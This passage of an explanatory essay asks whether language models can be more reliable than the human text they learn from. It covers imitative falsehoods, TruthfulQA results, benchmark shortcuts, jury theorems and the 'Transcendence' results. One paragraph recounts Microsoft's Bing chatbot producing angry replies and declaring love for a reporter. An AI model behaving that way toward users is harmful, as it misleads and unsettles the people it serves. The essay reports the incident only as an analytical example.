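# Whether language models can be more reliable than the human knowledge they are trained on

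## What it means for a model to be more reliable than its training data

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers build one by fitting it to an enormous body of writing, called the corpus. People wrote most of the corpus, and a good deal of it is wrong, vague, or true only in circumstances the writer left out. People bring medical, legal and scientific questions to products built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, so it matters whether a model must be as unreliable as the people who wrote its corpus. If it can be more reliable, it also matters which people it is more reliable than.

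For example, coughing cannot effectively stop a heart attack, which is a blockage of blood flow to the heart. Armas (2025) reports in *Why 'cough CPR' doesn't work (and what to do instead)* that a review for the American Heart Association's 2023 guidelines found no research on "cough CPR". But the advice has circulated on social media for years, and the fact-checker Full Fact published *Coughing does not protect you during a heart attack* (2023) in response to another round of Facebook posts.

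The myth may have grown out of a real hospital practice. The American Heart Association's *Cough CPR* explains that in a cardiac catheterization laboratory, where staff monitor the heart constantly, a nurse or doctor can coach a conscious patient with a sudden abnormal rhythm to cough hard every one to three seconds. This may keep enough blood reaching the brain for the few seconds before treatment. The Facebook post leaves out the monitor, the nurse and the abnormal rhythm.

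A corpus drawn from the web will probably contain the false advice, the corrections and the hospital practice. In *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack. An unmodified model in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) gave the opposite, correct answer to the same question. Two answers prove nothing about models in general, but both came from models that learned from human writing. Explaining how the answers could differ requires knowing how developers make such models.

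### How developers make a model

The first stage is next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The program works through the corpus, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the token which really did come next would have received a higher probability. Truth plays no part in the scoring. Freiberger (2025), in *Talking about truth with ChatGPT*, illustrates this with capital cities: a model completes "the capital of Equatorial Guinea is" with "Malabo" because that is what nearly always follows in the text. If enough people had written that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the same procedure would push a model towards Sydney. (She adds that real models get this one right.)

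This stage produces a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes it as approximating the distribution of text in a corpus that "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". The hallucinations in the title are plausible false statements that a model presents as fact.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a model's training target is different from the machinery that training produces, so a base model need not be just a table of which words tend to follow which. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person adding two numbers is not thinking about either. Similarly, a program trained to predict how sums end may develop a mechanism that adds. Much of the dispute is about how far models develop such mechanisms for questions about the world.

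Developers then post-train the base model, usually in two steps. First, people write good answers to many sample prompts, and the developers adjust the model towards those answers. Next, people rate the model's own outputs, and the developers train a second program, a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Human judgement enters at both steps, so a rater who believed in cough CPR would teach it to the model.

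A newer kind of post-training replaces the rater with a checker, a program that tests an answer by fixed rules, such as a calculator, a test suite for code or a proof checker. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, credits the paper on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with presenting this as a way to build reasoning models. By the end of that year, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling it the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models trained this way tend to write out intermediate steps before a final answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such systems have improved most in mathematics, coding and science. A checker can test arithmetic but not the answer to the coughing question, which depends on trials, physiology and the judgement of cardiologists.

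One step remains between the finished model and the words on the screen. The model yields probabilities over possible continuations, and other software has to pick one. The setting that governs the pick is the temperature. Suppose a model gives 60% to "no" and 40% to "yes" on the coughing question. At temperature 1 the software draws in just those proportions, and two users in five read the myth. At another temperature $\tau$ it in effect raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

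$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 0.5$ the split becomes 69 to 31, and at $\tau = 0.1$ it is 98 to 2. At $\tau = 0$ the software always takes the leading option, so every user reads "no". If "yes" had held the 60% instead, every user would have read the myth. Whether a low temperature helps accuracy therefore depends on which answer leads. Lin and colleagues generated their main results at temperature zero, so GPT-3's answer about coughing was the model's leading option and not the result of an unlucky draw.

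TruthfulQA calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it scores well in training because people often write it. For example, GPT-3 may have learned from its training text that coughing can stop a heart attack. The paper contrasts this kind of error with GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643), which the model gave because it had failed to learn multiplication from the text.

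### Reliability and its neighbours

Reliability is how often a source or system is right over a stated class of questions, including whether it is right again when asked again. Two models can get the same score when asked once but differ in how consistently they are right. For example, model A might answer eighty of a hundred questions correctly every time and the other twenty wrongly every time, while model B has an 80% chance of being right on each question each time. If we ask each question once, both models will get about eighty right. If we ask each question five times and count only those answered correctly all five times, A will still get eighty, but B will get only about thirty-three.

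If we instead count the questions on which at least one of five answers is right, A again gets eighty and B gets almost all hundred. This count is closer to capability, the best a system can do, which is what impressive demonstrations show. Capability is very useful to someone who can recognise the one good answer among the bad ones. For anyone else, B is only as useful as its reliability, which is much lower.

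Consistency between runs is a separate property. A is perfectly consistent, even on the twenty questions it always gets wrong. High reliability requires consistency, but consistency does not guarantee it. Kalai and colleagues found DeepSeek-V3 inconsistent when they asked it three times for the birthday of their paper's first author and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

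Engineers often use "reliability" to mean something closer to consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on practice in aviation and nuclear power to propose twelve metrics intended to be independent of raw accuracy. Its score for outcome consistency is the average of $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ over the tasks, where $\hat{p}$ is the success rate on each task over repeated runs. A gets a perfect 1 and B gets 0.36, but a system that failed every task every time would also get a perfect 1. That is sensible for someone who has to plan around a machine's failures. But the score can't show whether a model is right more often than the people it learned from, so a definition of reliability for that question has to include being right.

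A question can be asked again in different words. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, treats how answers change when a question is paraphrased as a separate dimension, robustness. A model that answers a question about coughing correctly when it is worded neutrally, but incorrectly when the user adds that a friend swears by coughing, is less reliable than a single test would suggest.

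A model is well calibrated, as Freiberger describes it, when about x% of the answers it gives with x% confidence are correct. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence and comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share of successes there. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. A model that attaches "50% sure" to every answer and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but unreliable. A model can also be reliable but poorly calibrated, if it is nearly always right and hedges everything. Good calibration does not correct wrong answers, but with it a user can judge from the stated confidence when to look elsewhere.

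A reliability figure can depend on which questions are asked and how "I don't know" is scored. Lin and colleagues wrote their 817 questions to draw false answers from models, choosing ones that some people answer falsely and discarding many that GPT-3 answered correctly, so a score on that set does not estimate how often a model is right in general. Under their definition, a model that replied "No comment" to everything would be perfectly truthful, so they also scored whether answers were informative. Reliability measurements should likewise count a response as right only if it answers the question, and report the share of refusals alongside the result.

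### More reliable than what?

"The training data" can refer to at least four standards with different levels of reliability, and much of the disagreement comes from people switching between them.

The lowest standard is the reliability of the average author. A model that reproduced its sources perfectly, including their errors, and was sampled at temperature 1 would match this standard but not exceed it.

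The best single author is harder to beat. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give this standard an exact form. Let $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be the experts whose outputs make up the training data, $\hat{f}$ the model that learned to imitate them, and $R$ the average score on a chosen set of test inputs. The model achieves transcendence when

$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

How demanding this standard is depends heavily on the test inputs. If they range over cardiology, aerodynamics and Russian novels, no single author does well, so the standard is low. If they cover only cardiology, the model has to beat a very good cardiologist. Owain Evans, who co-wrote *TruthfulQA*, wrote that models like GPT-4 and Claude 3 can beat non-experts on almost any question and still sometimes do worse than experts.

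A model can also be compared with the majority view in the corpus, which is the answer that most of the relevant text gives. This is a majority of text, not of people, so a post that ten thousand users copy counts ten thousand times unless the developers remove the duplicates. The majority view is more accurate than nearly any individual on many questions, but on some it is a common mistake.

The highest standard is the best that anyone could infer from the whole corpus, given unlimited time and perfect judgement. It includes conclusions that no author drew. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) imagine a cryptographer and a lawyer working out together whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal, which neither could do alone. Nobody can compute this standard for a real corpus, but it serves as a limit because a system would need information from outside the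 text to exceed it.

A made-up example with one real question in it shows how the standards differ. Three authors, X, Y and Z, write about ten questions. On eight of these, exactly one author is wrong (X on four, Y on two and Z on two). The ninth question is why an aircraft wing produces lift. X and Y give a popular explanation, that air crossing the longer upper surface must move faster to meet the air from below at the rear edge. NASA's *Equal Transit Theory Interactive* lists this among the wrong theories of lift found in encyclopedias, on websites and in some textbooks. Z is right, and describes the experiment in the University of Cambridge's *Airflow across a wing*, where a researcher filmed pulses of smoke and the air above the wing passed the rear edge before the air below had reached it. The tenth question needs one fact from X and another from Z, and all three authors get it wrong.

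X is right on four questions, Y on six and Z on seven, an average of about 5.7. A model that always wrote the majority answer would be right on eight. It would explain lift wrongly, even though its training data contains a correct account and the evidence for it. An ideal reader of the same three authors could get all ten right, provided the texts held enough evidence to settle the first eight. The model is therefore more reliable than its training data if the standard is the average author or the best one. It only equals the majority view, and it falls two short of what the text would support.

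### Three positions

On the inheritance view, a model that learns to reproduce human text also reproduces human error, so it cannot be more reliable than its sources. Those who believe models can learn beyond their sources argue that fallible authors make different mistakes, so a model fitted to all of them can be right more often than any one. On the outside-checks view, the model itself can remain fallible, because calculators, code execution and proof checkers can supply the reliability that the text lacks.

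The disagreement between inheritance and learning beyond the sources depends largely on whether people's errors are scattered, as on the first eight questions above, or concentrated on the same wrong answer, as they are for wings. It also depends on whether mathematics limits what any learner can achieve, and on the older question of whether a less reliable maker can produce a more reliable mind at all. Defenders of outside checks have to show that training on a checker's verdicts adds reliability that the text did not contain, and that the benefit extends to questions that have no checker, like the one about coughing. All sides need measurements of how often current models are right, but the people who make those measurements may be less reliable on the hardest questions than the system they are marking.

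## The case that models inherit the unreliability of human text

The inheritance view starts from the way developers score a model during training. Its basic argument, the imitation argument, has five steps:

1. Next-token prediction rewards a model for giving high probability to whatever people wrote next.
2. On some questions, people often write something false.
3. On those questions, a model gets the best score by giving the falsehood as much probability as its share of the text.
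4. A model with enough capacity and data comes close to the best score.
5. So a well-trained model states falsehoods about as often as the people who wrote the text.

The third step may look wrong, since knowing the truth ought to help a predictor. A short calculation shows why it doesn't. If the model gave probability $q$ to the token that really came next, training charges it a penalty of $-\ln q$. When a fraction $p(y)$ of similar passages continue with $y$, the average penalty is

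$$L = -\sum_y p(y)\,\ln q(y)$$

and this is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. Suppose 40% of the passages that answer the coughing question say that coughing works. Treating each answer as a single token, a model that gives the myth 40% pays 0.67 on average. A model that gives it only 1%, because it is false, pays 1.85, since four times in ten it incurs a penalty of 4.6. Training would push the second model back towards the myth.

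The fraction $p$ depends on the preceding words. The myth's share might be 2% after "cardiologists advise" and 95% after "share this with ten friends", and a good predictor would learn both figures. The argument therefore implies that in each kind of context, the model will be wrong about as often as people writing in that context, even if it has picked up the truth. Some people reach a similar conclusion from the old principle that an effect cannot exceed its cause, but the imitation argument depends only on the scoring rule.

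### Sentences that leave out their circumstances

A stronger version of the argument does not assume that anyone wrote anything false. *Epistemic Rubber Ducking with Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of GPT-3 naming Theresa May as the UK's prime minister just after Rishi Sunak took office. GPT-3's corpus consisted of text from before 2020, and May was prime minister from 2016 to 2019. Most of the sentences that called her prime minister were true when people wrote them, so deleting every false sentence from the corpus would not have removed them.

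"Water boils at 100 °C" has the same weakness, because it leaves out the pressure. It is true at sea-level pressure, but in Denver, about 1,600 metres up, water boils at around 95 °C. People who live near the sea rarely mention the pressure because they rarely need to. A learner that sees the sentence without its setting learns something vaguer than the speaker knew, which is that water usually boils at 100 °C under some unspecified conditions.

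The philosopher Charles Travis argues that this kind of dependence occurs throughout language. *Just what is it that makes Travis's examples so different, so appealing?* describes one example, now with a literature of its own, in which someone has painted the leaves of a Japanese maple green. If the owner says the leaves are green to a photographer who wants a green background, she speaks truly, but if she says it to a botanist who wants green leaves to study, she speaks falsely. The words, their meanings and the leaves are the same both times. Travis (2008), in *Occasion-sensitivity*, concludes that the meaning of a sentence does not determine its truth conditions, which are how the world has to be for the sentence to be true.

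On Travis's view, adding "at sea-level pressure" to the boiling-point sentence leaves the same difficulty, because whether salted tap water counts as water also depends on the occasion. *The Work of Charles Travis a Contemporary Overview* (2018) treats this dependence as a new problem for standard theories, which explain a sentence's meaning by its truth conditions. Other philosophers have tried to explain the maple example by something particular to colour words. For example, "green" might have a hidden slot for whether the speaker means the surface or the natural colour. A learner would then have a limited number of slots to fill, whereas on Travis's view no list of slots could be complete.

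Early AI researchers ran into this problem when they tried to write common sense down as logical axioms. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, written in 1986, John McCarthy considers the axiom that birds can fly. It needs exceptions for penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet in concrete, and anyone can keep inventing more. By then, logicians had developed rules that let a program conclude that a bird can fly unless the known facts point to something abnormal. McCarthy thought these rules were a real advance, but he could still think of situations in which any given set of axioms failed, and he wrote that "there simply isn't a most general context". Even with "the book is on the table", a critic could ask how much gravity a spacecraft needs before anything in it is "on" anything else.

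McCarthy's proposed solution was to attach a context to every axiom. Narrower contexts would inherit facts from wider ones unless someone had entered an exception. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, came to do something similar by hand. Its staff typed in common-sense statements and grouped them into "microtheories", each with its own assumptions. A web corpus doesn't group statements this way. McCarthy also explained that people leave out the context when they write because it is convenient to say that the book is on the table without specifying the time, the book or the table.

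A model therefore has to work out the circumstances from the surrounding text, and people disagree about how well it can. *Epistemic Rubber Ducking* is pessimistic. It argues that all human knowledge belongs to particular times, places and disciplines, whereas a model has no fixed position and takes on whatever character the prompt suggests. One piece of evidence it gives is that GPT-3 got much better at maths if the user told it that it was a great mathematician. In a 2026 note, the author says that models have improved enormously since the essay was written but that its core argument holds up.

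That evidence can also support the opposite conclusion. If the words "great mathematician" improve the answers, the model has learned something about which contexts go with which answers. Physics textbooks state the pressure when they give a boiling point, and mountain cookery sites explain why pasta takes longer at altitude. A model trained on both could connect boiling point with altitude and apply the connection to a town that neither mentions. The missing circumstances do lasting harm only where neither the corpus nor the question contains a clue to them, as when nobody tells the model today's date. How much accuracy a model must lose in such cases is a mathematical question. Travis's view doesn't settle the matter either, because people understand each other on new occasions without a complete list of the circumstances that matter. His view shows that a single sentence doesn't contain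 its circumstances, but a model may still be able to recover them from many sentences together.

### Reasoning as a by-product

*We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, a post from 2023, extends the argument from facts to reasoning. It uses the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition of rationality as whatever systematically produces accurate beliefs or achieves goals, and points out that next-token prediction directly rewards neither. Earlier game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which played Go, were rewarded for winning. In the post's main example, a language model learning from records of chess games gets the same reward whether the player wins or loses, so it learns to find the move that such a player would make, which may not be the best one.

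On this account, a model reasons well when it is continuing the kind of text in which people reason well. The author calls such rationality "incidental" and infers that it is brittle, because the model can stop emulating a careful reasoner and emulate something else instead. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, had recently produced angry replies to a user and declared its love for a reporter. The author thought this happened because the conversation had come to resemble the many quarrels in its training text, not because the chatbot had feelings. Similarly, a model might answer someone's questions about coughing as a physician would, then switch to the kind of replies found on a forum if the exchange started to resemble an argument there.

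A commenter replied that a model can learn reasoning from text either by emulating people who show their work or by predicting people's results when the work isn't shown. An invoice, for instance, may give the total without the addition. To predict that total, a model must either draw on other texts that show the steps or develop its own process, which need not resemble human reasoning. (Yudkowsky has made a related point about how much prediction can require.) The commenter thought GPT-4 might already be doing this, since it seemed able to handle complicated problems without writing out intermediate steps.

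The author accepted that models would become more rational as they improved, but saw no guarantee that the number of ways they could fail would reach zero.

I think the commenter's point refutes the idea that a model can reason only by copying human reasoning, but not the third step of the imitation argument. Training still rewards the model for predicting what people wrote, even if its process resembles nobody's thinking. People mostly wrote the right totals on invoices, so the best way to predict those is to add, but the best way to predict what they wrote about coughing is to repeat the myth as often as they did.

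An incidental ability is also not necessarily brittle. Arithmetic was incidental to human evolution, and most people can still add when they are angry. Whether a model still reasons well in a hostile conversation has to be measured, and one chatbot's behaviour in 2023 is weak evidence about models three years later. In footnotes, the author also limits the claim to the first stage of training and says that later stages might change the conclusion, although the author knew of no results at the time that were significant enough to do so. Training against checkers, which rewards right answers directly, became a major stage of development only afterwards.

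### TruthfulQA and the larger models that did worse

Lin and colleagues tested a prediction of the imitation argument. A larger model fits its corpus more closely, so it should make fewer mistakes like GPT-3's failed multiplication but produce more imitative falsehoods. Lin and colleagues called the second trend "inverse scaling" because models usually improve with size.

The 817 questions covered 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Of the questions, 437 remained after filtering against GPT-3, and the other 380 were never filtered. One participant answered 250 of them as a human baseline, with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each. The participant answered truthfully 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. Many of the model's true answers were evasive, and only 21% of all its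 answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's.

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 explained that a mirror is a piece of glass, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The figures for GPT-3 with its default prompt show the trend, but they also show a complication. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.)

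| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

Truthfulness fell by almost half from the smallest model to the largest. When answers had to be informative as well as true, the largest model did slightly better than the smallest, because much of the small model's advantage came from true but uninformative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which didn't allow evasive answers. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, from a family of open models trained on a different corpus, was 12% less truthful than the smallest. Evasive answers therefore don't fully explain the inverse scaling, though the headline figures exaggerate how much worse the larger models were for someone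 who wanted an answer.

Lin and colleagues also had to rule out odd wording as the cause of the false answers. They edited one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, and the larger models did better on these controls. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. The GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend as GPT-3, although nobody had selected questions to defeat them. Together, these results make a good case that the models learned many of their false answers from people.

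The trend did not last. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues reported results for newer models whose developers had gone beyond plain next-token prediction on web text. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human preferences and given WebGPT a browser, and DeepMind had filtered Gopher's corpus more heavily for scientific sources. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. All of them improved on the original GPT-3, and in the families tested at several sizes, scores began to rise with size again among the largest models. Without the trained-in prompt, Anthropic's models again did worse as they got larger. A straight-line extrapolation predicted that even an InstructGPT model with $10^{20}$ parameters would score only 48% on the multiple-choice task, but Lin and colleagues expected faster progress.

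Progress was much faster. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a new version with two options per question. They also reported that inverse scaling seemed to have disappeared, even among recent base models. The base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for much of the improvement.

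By then the test had become harder to interpret. Its multiple-choice version often listed several wrong answers that were paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could do well by picking the odd one out. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner calculated that a simple decision procedure could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions. The two-option version was a response to his criticism. Evans and colleagues doubted that models had been exploiting the flaw, because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the longer list. This is weak evidence, because random guessing would score 50% with two options and about 20% with five.

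The new version also has shortcuts. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length and number of negations. Without the questions, it told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. According to the paper's web page, a quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly natural in a test about misconceptions, where the truth is often "no". But a model could still score well above chance by learning to contradict.

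The questions and the answer key also have problems. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) points out that public tests inevitably enter training corpora, so a high score may reflect memorized answers. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some reference answers are wrong or out of date. A model that has learned to avoid well-known myths can also still invent a birthday or a court case. A high score today is therefore poor evidence that a model is reliable in general, though the old low scores are still good evidence that next-token prediction could teach a model popular mistakes, at least in the models of 2021.

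### From base models to every model

The imitation argument works for a base model if the model has learned the proportions in its corpus well and its answers are sampled at temperature 1. In each kind of context, it will state falsehoods about as often as they appear in the text it learned from. At temperature zero, where the most probable answer is always chosen, its error rate can be higher or lower than that. A prompt can also give the model a context in which people make fewer mistakes. So even for base models, the argument does not show that the answers must be as unreliable as the average author's.

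To cover products such as ChatGPT and Claude, the argument needs the further premise that everything developers add after next-token prediction also comes from people and brings their errors with it. For example, a rater who believes in cough CPR may prefer answers that recommend it. The premise that post-training makes no difference would be harder to defend, because chat models beat base models of similar ability on TruthfulQA.

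But raters don't have to be typical of the people who wrote the corpus. A developer can hire cardiologists, or give raters time to look things up, and the ratings will then contain fewer mistakes than the text did. The premise would have to be that raters' errors are at least as common as the errors they correct, and the imitation argument doesn't support that. This premise is even harder to defend for checkers. A calculator follows rules that people wrote, but it doesn't make the mistakes they make when multiplying 1241 by 123.

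## The case that learning from many fallible authors can beat each of them

People who believe that models can learn beyond their sources make two arguments. The prediction argument is that predicting what a person will write next can take more ability than the person needed to write it. The pooling argument is that the mistakes of different authors can cancel out. The two often appear together, but the prediction argument is about what a model could work out, while the pooling argument is directly about what it tells someone who asks a question.

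### Predicting a person can be harder than being one

Yudkowsky argues that training a model to predict human text doesn't limit it to human ability. One of his examples is a list on the web of products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to choose two primes, say 1,009 and 2,003, and multiply them to get 2,021,027. A model reads from left to right, so it has to factor 2,021,027 to give "1,009" a high probability. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer do that in a reasonable time, but a model that managed it would still get a lower training penalty.

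Yudkowsky gave two more examples in the comments on *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, a post whose own argument is about pooling. In the first, a web page lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash is quick to compute from a text but practically impossible to turn back into it. In the second, a developer trains a model on scientific papers up to 2010, then asks it to write papers from 2020 given only their titles and dates. Another commenter objected that a paper about a newly found bacterium reports facts that no earlier paper determines. The reply was that people can still piece together some discoveries from what they already have. Darwin, for example, correctly inferred from an oddly shaped orchid that a moth with a very long proboscis must exist. A model that pieced together even a few such discoveries would be a better predictor.

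Critics have mostly accepted that the task has no human ceiling but questioned what follows from that. One critic imagines a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that learns to win a third of its games is doing no better than random play. Knowing how hard a task is to do perfectly therefore doesn't help much in predicting what a learner will pick up from it. A model has limited capacity, and it will usually reduce its average penalty faster by getting better at predicting ordinary prose than by learning to crack a list of hashes.

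Critics and defenders also disagree about what a model learns from human mistakes. Yudkowsky points out that someone can predict exactly which mistake you will make without being as error-prone as you are. For example, a teacher who knows that a pupil will forget to carry the one is better at arithmetic than the pupil. The critics answer that nobody can predict random slips, and that the easiest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to go through the same faulty steps, so a model might learn the fault along with the skill.

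A model may also copy its reasoning from people instead of developing its own. If it predicts how a news story will end more accurately by imitating a person reasoning about the story than by naming the outcome directly, it is using methods that people already had. Only experiments can determine whether a model copies its reasoning or develops its own, and the answer may vary by subject.

The prediction argument therefore shows that training on human text does not necessarily limit a model to human level, but it gives no reason to expect any particular model to exceed that level.

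### Better prediction and more truth

Even a model that predicted text far better than any of its authors might not make more true statements, because its training would still reward it for predicting their mistakes.

In the coughing example, where 40% of passages endorsed the myth, the lowest possible average penalty was 0.67. If the model learns to distinguish two equally common kinds of page, one that endorses the myth 78% of the time and another that endorses it 2% of the time, its average penalty falls to 0.31. But at temperature 1, it still endorses the myth 40% of the time across both kinds of page. It endorses the myth less often only if a prompt points it to the more careful kind.

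Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether next-token prediction favours true answers when they are no more common than false ones. Each of 5,000 mathematical problems appeared twice in the corpus, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the corpus and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other. Krestnikov scored each model by dividing the probability it gave to the correct solution by the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error-making program could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its corpus would score 50%.

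| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest model gave correct solutions more probability than their share of the corpus, and the figure was almost the same for a second corpus. The smaller models' low scores are partly an artifact of the measure, because small models assign some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in the corpus. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, no model favored the correct solutions. Scores in that case were a little below 50%, largely because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter strings get more probability.

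Krestnikov also trained models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters on corpora that differed in how the wrong answer to each problem was chosen. When the choice followed a pattern that a model could learn, the correct share fell from 55% to 43%, because the models could predict more about the errors. They still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the particular wrong answer that the pattern picked.

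Krestnikov started from the idea that a model compresses its corpus and that random errors are hard to compress. Two experiments designed to confirm this idea failed to do so, and the results give little reason to hope that a model will move towards the truth simply because it predicts better. But these were small models working on textbook mathematics, and the truth did prevail over one false rule of a different design, so it is still unclear which errors training filters out.

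A model could be more reliable than its sources even if training does not favour true answers. Krestnikov criticises the usual test for whether it does, which compares the correct answer with a single wrong one. Suppose half of the answers in a corpus are correct and the other half are spread evenly over twelve different mistakes. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each mistake about 4%. The correct answer is twelve times as likely as any single mistake, but only because the mistakes split their half between them. The test can therefore make copied frequencies look like a preference for truth. A user who sees only the most likely answer still gets the correct one, and the pooling argument depends on this.

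### Galton's ox and Condorcet's theorem

*Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* introduces pooling with a result from Francis Galton, who collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a fair in 1906. The median guess, 1,207 pounds, was within 1% of the actual weight of 1,198 pounds. The post concludes that a language model is limited by the wisdom of the crowd, not by that of its individual members.

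One commenter on the post saw no reason why bias, which averaging doesn't remove, shouldn't account for most of the error. Another questioned how the post measures noise, which is by the difference in likelihood between each word of a text and the likeliest word that could have stood in its place. Under that measure, good writers who avoid the obvious word are rated as noisy.

Weights also have a middle, whereas many of the answers in a corpus don't. Nobody can average "yes" and "no". On such questions a crowd has to vote, and the mathematics of voting for the truth goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. It has two conditions:

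1. Each voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ is greater than one half (competence).
2. Whether some voters are right gives no information about whether the others are (independence).

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters $n$ (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. The probability is

$$P_n = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

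If three authors are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$. The majority is then right 78.4% of the time. With eleven authors, this rises to about 92%, and with 101 it is above 99.99%. John von Neumann used majority voting to design reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

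Under the same formula, a majority vote is less accurate than a single author if each author is usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of eleven 25%.

Authors who never copy one another may still not be independent, because they can go wrong together after reading the same textbook or seeing the same misleading evidence. According to the encyclopedia entry, holding all the shared influences fixed can make the votes independent again, but the competence condition then fails in some circumstances, because the evidence misleads most people. The entry therefore rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, though it regards the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable as defensible.

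A crowd can more easily pick the right answer when a question has many possible answers, because the correct one needs only more votes than any single wrong one. Suppose 100 authors are each right 20% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over 50 wrong answers. The correct answer then gets about 20 votes, and each wrong answer gets fewer than two.

### How a low temperature turns imitation into a vote

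A language model trained to predict text doesn't hold an election. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues work out when its answers nevertheless come out as if it had. They start with an ideal case. Experts $f_1, \dots, f_k$ answer the same kinds of question, each is equally likely to have supplied any given answer in the training data, and the model has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. The trained model $\hat{f}$ then gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ the average of the probabilities that the experts give it:

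$$\hat{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

A model's expected score $R$ is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so the averaging carries straight through:

$$R(\hat{f}) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A perfect imitator's score is the average of its experts' scores, so it can't exceed the best expert's score. Plain imitation therefore never achieves transcendence under these assumptions. This result is a formal proof of the earlier imitation argument, given the same assumptions.

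The proof holds only at temperature 1. If every expert always gives one fixed answer, the model $\hat{f}$ assigns each answer a probability equal to the share of experts who chose it. At temperature zero, the model therefore gives the answer that the most experts chose.

Pooling can help even more when experts don't always give the same answer. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two experts and three options. To add numbers to their case, suppose the first expert chooses the correct option 40% of the time and wrong option L 60% of the time, while the second chooses the correct option 40% of the time and wrong option R 60% of the time. Each expert's most frequent choice is wrong. Their average gives 30% to L, 40% to the correct option and 30% to R, so a model that learns this average is right every time at temperature zero.

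In general, a model beats its best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always taking the leading answer would beat that expert. Zhang and colleagues prove that this condition holds in two simple cases. In the first, a single expert knows the best answer but with some probability $\rho$ picks at random among all possible answers. With ten possible answers and $\rho = 0.9$, this expert gives the correct answer 19% of the time and each wrong answer 9% of the time. The correct answer still leads, so a model that learns from this expert and always takes the leading answer is always right.

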